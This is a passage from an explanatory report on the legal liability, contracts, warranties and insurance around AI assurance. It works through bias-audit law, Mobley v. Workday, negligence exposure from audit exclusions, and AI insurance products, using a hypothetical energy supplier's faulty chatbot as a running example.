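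Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because the law covers only software that largely replaces or heavily influences human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

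Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. An employer that had no audit therefore ran little risk of a fine, while one that published a poor result gave potential claimants useful evidence.

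Connecticut took a lighter approach to hiring software in 2026. Employers must tell people about the software but need not commission a bias audit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. According to Mondaq, they must still be able to monitor and defend tools they buy from vendors.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software concerns whether the vendor can be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday for discrimination in federal court in California. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which supported his claim that software had made the decision.

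In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday's software some of their traditional work of deciding whom to reject. Lin distinguished the software from a spreadsheet, which only sorts candidates as the employer directs. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so they could join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

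If Mobley's theory succeeds, rejected applicants will have a second company to sue, but employers won't escape liability. Under US law an employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if it took care and didn't intend to discriminate. A bias audit may still help the employer show that the method measured something the job required and that no fairer alternative was available.

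The theory would be harder to apply to an assurance vendor. A firm that audits hiring software doesn't choose among candidates, so it probably isn't the employer's agent in Lin's sense. Vendors whose software rejects applicants are more exposed to liability.

### Banks and outside models

Under US bank regulators' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, a bank remains responsible for a service it buys from a vendor and must meet the same legal requirements as if it had done the work itself. A bank may use SOC 2 reports and certificates when it checks a supplier, but it should consider whether they cover the service it is buying.

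In April 2026 the regulators replaced their older guidance on the risk of relying on inaccurate models. Under the new guidance, they still expect banks to manage the risks of models they buy, but it does not cover generative or agentic AI. A bank with a customer-service chatbot therefore has to work mainly from the supplier guidance and its general duty to operate safely. Neither the model guidance nor the supplier guidance has the force of a statute. But in practice, an examiner who asks why a bank trusted a model will not accept the vendor's certificate as a complete answer.

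### How a report can hurt its buyer

A negligence claimant usually has to show that the defendant knew about a risk or should have known. A dated test report can establish this, for example if it describes a fault the buyer never fixed. A list of exclusions can also count against the buyer, because it shows that the buyer knew which parts of the system nobody had checked.

Specific exclusions are the most dangerous for a buyer. "We did not test advice about gas appliances" identifies a hazard that someone at Brackwater should have dealt with before launch. A general exclusion such as "Testing cannot identify every fault" contains no information about Brackwater's chatbot, and a jury would probably regard it as standard wording.

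A vendor's disclaimer can also weaken the buyer's defence. Mindgard's contract makes the buyer bear all the risk of relying on its test results. If Brackwater had bought its test on those terms and told a jury that it relied on the report, the injured customer's lawyer could read the jury the term and ask why Brackwater trusted results that its own tester wouldn't take responsibility for. Brackwater could fairly reply that nearly every tester uses similar terms, and this reply would be more persuasive if Brackwater had checked the results itself.

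Confidentiality terms like Mindgard's may also favour the claimant. A court could order Brackwater to hand over the report, but Brackwater might need the tester's consent to volunteer it in its own defence.

Some companies ask their lawyers to commission tests, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results secret, but it doesn't always. After its 2019 data breach, Capital One had to give claimants a report that its lawyers had commissioned from the security firm Mandiant, because the court thought the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. A company also can't normally rely on the favourable parts of a privileged report and withhold the rest.

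Avoiding tests altogether is also risky, because a company can be careless by failing to look for an obvious danger. Ignorance is therefore a poor defence for an energy supplier whose chatbot gives advice about boilers.

### A report that left out gas safety

Now suppose the audit Brackwater wants to rely on excluded the feature that failed. The report gives the chatbot a good score on tariffs and meter readings, then lists gas appliances as untested and recommends a separate check before launch. The tester offered to do that check for $4,000, but Brackwater's project manager declined. Brackwater then launched the chatbot with the feature switched on.

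The report now helps the injured customer more than it helps Brackwater, because the good score concerns other topics, the exclusion shows that Brackwater knew about the gap, and the tester's offer shows how cheaply Brackwater could have closed it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If there was a 2% chance of a $500,000 injury, the expected loss was $10,000, and a check likely to prevent it was worth more than $4,000. Courts rarely calculate negligence this way, and the 2% is a guess, but a jury would easily understand the comparison.

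Although the exclusion proves that Brackwater knew of a gap, she would still have to prove that the check would probably have caught the bad advice and prevented the injury. If the tester would have asked only about lighting pilot lights, Brackwater could argue that the check would have missed the error about blocked flues.

In California, section 8898.4 wouldn't protect Brackwater. Even if the audit followed an identified standard, the jury could consider what the audit left out. In Connecticut, if an IVO's approved scope left out gas safety, Brackwater couldn't use the IVO's verification against this claim at all.

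Brackwater's position would be much better if it had acted on the exclusion. Suppose it had switched off gas advice and sent those questions to a trained adviser, but a software fault let one through. The report would help show that Brackwater read the warning and took a sensible precaution, although the customer could still argue that Brackwater should have tested the change.

A middle case is harder. Suppose Brackwater's engineers asked the chatbot 200 questions about gas appliances and found no dangerous answers. That result is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1.5%. That rate might be tolerable for questions about opening hours, but a jury could well find it too high for advice that can injure someone.

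Brackwater should therefore go through the exclusions before launch and record, for each one, whether it tested the feature, switched it off or accepted the risk, who decided, and why. If the chatbot later fails, that record may be better evidence of care than the tester's score. The claimant will also have access to the record, so if Brackwater accepts a risk, it needs a reason it would be willing to defend in court.

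## Covering the loss that disclaimers leave with the buyer

Good records may help Brackwater defend a claim, but they don't pay for a loss it has to bear. Before signing, it can ask its vendors to accept more of that loss. It can also buy a warranty or insurance that pays when an AI system fails.

### What to ask the vendor for

The easiest change to negotiate is probably a higher liability cap for a few named failures. A vendor that normally caps its liability at a year's fees might accept a cap five times higher for losses caused by releasing an untested update or misreporting a test result. A careful vendor can control those failures, so it risks little by agreeing. It will resist a higher cap for "any harmful output", because no vendor can prevent every harmful output.

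A higher cap is useless if the vendor hasn't broken a promise, and guardrail vendors usually promise nothing about what their filters will catch. Brackwater should therefore also ask for a measurable performance promise that names the version, the test, the minimum score and what the vendor owes if the product falls short. For example, Armilla, which sells AI insurance on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, tested a model that MKIII sells to credit unions to predict which borrowers will default. Armilla issued a warranty that pays for verified losses if the model's accuracy falls below a set threshold (Armilla, 2025). The announcement doesn't give the threshold or the maximum payout.

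Loan predictions suit this kind of promise because the lender eventually learns who defaulted. A chatbot's answers are harder to score, and an accuracy target ignores what each error costs. Suppose Brackwater had a promise that its chatbot would be 95% accurate. The chatbot answers 100,000 questions and gets its usual 3% wrong, plus another 1,400 about the rebate. Its accuracy is still 95.6%, so the promise hasn't been broken, although Brackwater owes $840,000. Brackwater would do better with a separate, much stricter target for answers that offer customers money.

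An indemnity helps when outsiders sue, because it usually covers legal fees as well as damages. But the vendor may not have the money to honor it. The EU's notified bodies must carry liability insurance, but few assurance vendors face such a requirement. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* warns that technology companies' errors and omissions (E&O) policies, which cover professional mistakes, typically exclude liability that a company took on by giving an indemnity. Brackwater should ask the vendor's broker to confirm in writing that the policy covers the indemnity.

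Brackwater may gain more by negotiating to remove or cap the indemnity it owes the vendor. Under terms like Guardrails AI's, that indemnity could cost Brackwater the whole $840,000.

Finally, Brackwater can ask its tester to let named outsiders rely on the report, up to an agreed sum. This doesn't pay Brackwater anything, but it could help Brackwater win a client such as the housing association, which could then claim from the tester if the report was prepared carelessly. Brackwater should make sure the tester can't recover the cost of such a claim from Brackwater.

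### Indemnities that depend on safety filters

Under Microsoft's copyright commitment, using an assurance tool shifts a loss from the customer to Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) promises to defend commercial customers if a third party sues them for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants or Azure OpenAI Service. It will also pay any judgment or settlement, as long as the customer used the guardrails and content filters built into the products.

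Suppose Brackwater uses Azure OpenAI to write a leaflet, and a publisher wins $400,000 because the leaflet copies its text. Microsoft pays if Brackwater used the required filters, but Brackwater probably pays if an engineer had switched them off because they slowed the system down. Under Microsoft's wording, this seems to be true even if the filters would have missed the copied passage.

Leaving the filters on their default settings may not be enough to keep Microsoft's copyright protection. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* explained that the detectors for copied text and code, and for attempts to manipulate the model, were off by default. Customers had to turn some of them on for certain uses to stay protected. If an application has several uses, Microsoft requires the customer to take the measures listed for each.

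Microsoft also decides which products qualify. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert reports that Microsoft removed Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants, from the list without announcing the change. A buyer that relies on this protection should keep dated records of its filter settings and check the list at each renewal.

The arrangement resembles a burglary policy that requires good locks. The filter makes a loss less likely, and the promise covers losses that still occur. A guardrail vendor could, for example, make a similar promise to pay up to $300,000 if a false offer reaches a customer, provided the buyer kept the filter on its recommended settings.

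### Warranties with a set limit

Security companies have sold warranties of this kind for about a decade. In 2016 SentinelOne began offering up to $1,000 for each computer that ransomware encrypted despite its software, with a maximum of $1 million per customer. CrowdStrike followed in 2018 with up to $1 million towards breach costs for customers of one of its managed services. A customer doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless, but must usually have installed the software as instructed. The payment can also be far smaller than the loss. At $1,000 a computer, a company with 200 encrypted computers would get at most $200,000, even if a week's closure cost it millions.

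One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) shows how Armilla's warranty applied this idea to AI. If an AI model fell short of the performance or fairness scores in Armilla's assessment, its buyer could claim up to the model's annual cost, with no deductible. The premium was 3% to 5% of the subscription. Armilla also charged $10,000 to $20,000 for the assessment, though one fee covered every client buying the same model.

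If Brackwater's $30,000 guardrail qualified on those terms, the warranty would cost $900 to $1,500 a year, not counting the assessment, and pay at most $30,000. The maximum payout plus a full recovery under a typical cap would total $60,000, or about 7% of the rebates.

The exclusions are a bigger problem for a guardrail buyer. The sample terms excluded failures caused by an "adversarial attack", and stopping such attacks is one of the main reasons to buy a guardrail. They also excluded uses that fell within the limitations in the vendor's terms of service, so a broad disclaimer there could also narrow the warranty. Before claiming, the buyer had to notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem.

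### Insurance for AI failures

Standalone AI insurance can pay much more. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* advertises cover of up to $25 million per company and $5 million per model. The policy covers third-party claims over, for example, wrong answers, mistakes by AI agents and data leaks. In one of Armilla's examples, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy the retailer doesn't offer, and customers bring a class action. The insurance pays the settlement and agreed defence costs, above the deductible and within the limit.

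That is almost exactly what happened to Brackwater, although a real claim would depend on the wording of its policy. Brackwater would also need to call the insurer before promising to honour the rebates, because liability policies commonly exclude payments the policyholder makes without the insurer's consent.

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells three forms of its aiSure cover, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first backs a vendor's performance guarantee to its customers, the second pays a company for its own losses when AI it uses underperforms, and the third covers lawsuits. Munich Re says its AI cover doesn't require anyone to be legally liable, so Brackwater wouldn't have to argue over whether a vendor was careless.

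The company still has to show that the agreed trigger occurred. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* describes a product from the insurer Mosaic and aiSure that pays up to €15 million when a system misses a pre-agreed accuracy target. Brackwater's rebate error would not trigger a payout under a 95% target. A buyer needs to negotiate the trigger as carefully as the coverage limit.

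ElevenLabs publishes its test count for the insurance linked to the AIUC-1 certificate, but not the policy's limits, price or exclusions. A company using its voice agents should ask whether it can claim on the policy directly or must first establish that ElevenLabs is liable.

According to *What to Make of AIUC-1*, the founders of AIUC, the start-up behind the certificate, answer criticism of its several roles by arguing that losses on certified agents would hurt the company. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out that AIUC earns commissions on a partner insurer's policies and does not carry the full risk of claims. Some of those commissions are contingent, so bad results could still reduce AIUC's income, but that is a weaker incentive than paying the claims.

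| Offer | What triggers payment | Published limit | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's copyright commitment | A copyright claim over AI output | No fixed sum in the promise | Filter settings and the list of covered products |
| Armilla's warranty, 2024 sample | Performance below the assessed scores | The model's annual cost | Exclusion of adversarial attacks |
| Armilla's liability insurance | An outsider's claim over an AI failure | $25 million per company, $5 million per model | Deductible and policy wording |
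| Mosaic and Munich Re's cover | Missing an agreed accuracy target | €15 million | Whether a rare, costly error would count |
| ElevenLabs' AIUC-1 policy | Not published | Not published | Who can claim |

Standalone AI policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, for coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

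### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Companies may need this insurance because their existing policies are changing. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary policies used to cover many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover injury, property damage, and certain other harms such as defamation.

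CG 40 47, the broadest exclusion, removes cover for all of these if they arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation. CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

Form CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". Brackwater's chatbot clearly qualifies. A guardrail that only allows or blocks messages might not, though an insurer could argue that a refusal is a response.

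It isn't clear how many policies contain these exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had counted 4,078 state filing records by 31 July, 2,369 of them in force. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't put it in anyone's policy, so the count doesn't establish the headline claim of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Large insurers including Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. But an executive who helped write the ISO forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

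For Brackwater, the effect depends on the type of loss. General liability insurance covers claims like the $500,000 one over the boiler injury, but CG 40 47 would probably remove that cover. The rebates are purely financial, so a general liability policy would be unlikely to cover them anyway. An E&O policy might, unless it has its own AI exclusion. If an attacker stole customer records through the chatbot, Brackwater would claim on its cyber policy. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of cover for AI risks so far.

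The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for E&O and directors' policies. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026) quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. Many guardrails fit that description. A guardrail vendor with this exclusion may be uninsured for failures of its main product, so a buyer that negotiates a higher liability cap should also ask to see the vendor's policy.

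Jones Day, a law firm, advises policyholders to negotiate before renewal. Policyholders can ask the insurer to drop the AI exclusion, define AI more narrowly or exempt incidental use. Fenwick warns that separate exclusions can leave a loss that no policy covers, so a company should also compare its policies.

### How much of a loss the buyer keeps

Suppose a chatbot failure costs a buyer $2,000,000, and the vendor's liability cap is $60,000. The table compares this case with one where the contract raises the cap to $300,000 and insurance pays $1,000,000. The yearly figures assume a 2% chance of the loss each year.

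| | Standard cap, no insurance | Higher cap and insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Insurer pays | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Buyer keeps | $1,940,000 | $700,000 |
| Buyer's expected loss per year | $38,800 | $14,000 |

The better terms reduce the expected loss by $24,800 a year, with $20,000 coming from the insurance and $4,800 from the higher cap. An insurer that expects to pay $20,000 a year in claims has to charge more than that to cover its costs, so the buyer will probably lose money on the policy in an average year. Insurance can still be worth buying if an uninsured loss of $1,940,000 would bankrupt the company.

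These figures assume that the vendor is liable, which is often the weakest assumption. If an attack gets past a guardrail and the vendor has broken no promise, the vendor pays nothing under either cap. The buyer then bears a loss of $2,000,000 without insurance or $1,000,000 with it. If the chance that the vendor is liable is only 30%, the higher cap is worth $1,440 a year, not $4,800. A clear performance promise could therefore be worth more than a further increase in the cap.

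The figures also assume that the vendor can pay and that the insurer doesn't take over the buyer's claim against the vendor. If the insurer paid $1,000,000 and then collected the vendor's $300,000 for itself, the buyer would keep $1,000,000 and its expected loss would rise to $20,000 a year. The rules on who gets the vendor's money first vary, so the buyer should settle this in the policy. It should also check that the vendor's contract doesn't waive a claim the insurer expects to take over.

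### Whether insurers will demand better evidence

Supporters of AI insurance hope it will also improve the evidence. In Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compares AI testing with car safety, where independent bodies, not Toyota, carry out the crash tests. Car insurers helped build car safety standards. An insurer pays when faults cause a loss, which gives it a reason to look for them that a tester with a liability cap lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* also relies on insurers to encourage audits. It urges governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for AI exclusions, and to require explicit AI cover when they buy from the leading developers.

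Some insurers already combine coverage with an assessment of the AI system. Armilla (2026) says that each of its liability policies includes an independent certification of the system. Munich Re reviews how a developer builds and updates its model, then uses past results to estimate the chance that it will underperform. It charges lower premiums for better and more stable models.

But insurers can also sell cover without testing anything. A premium of a few hundred dollars can't pay for a technical assessment that costs $10,000. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for financial advisers, describes insurers asking about AI usage policies, data controls and staff training. He could not confirm that AI governance was a decisive factor for them yet. A company can answer such questions well even if its chatbot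 tells customers about rebates that don't exist.

Excluding AI is simpler still. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, since her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, but the filings are consistent with her view. One reason for excluding AI, according to Lyons, is that a single faulty system can cause thousands of identical claims at once, and insurers have little loss history to show how often that happens. Better testing would only partly address this. Testing Brackwater's chatbot, for example, wouldn't show an insurer how many of its other customers depend on the same underlying model.

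Insurers will probably test when the policy is large enough to justify the cost. Suppose an insurer considering $1,000,000 of cover doesn't know whether the yearly chance of a full loss is 1% or 5%. Its expected claims are either $10,000 or $50,000, so a $15,000 test that shows which could be worthwhile. For a policy with a $20,000 limit, the two figures differ by only $800, and the insurer will use a questionnaire or exclude AI. Better evidence is therefore likely to reach large buyers first. A buyer whose insurer does commission a test should ask for the results, since the insurer will have relied on them in risking its own money.
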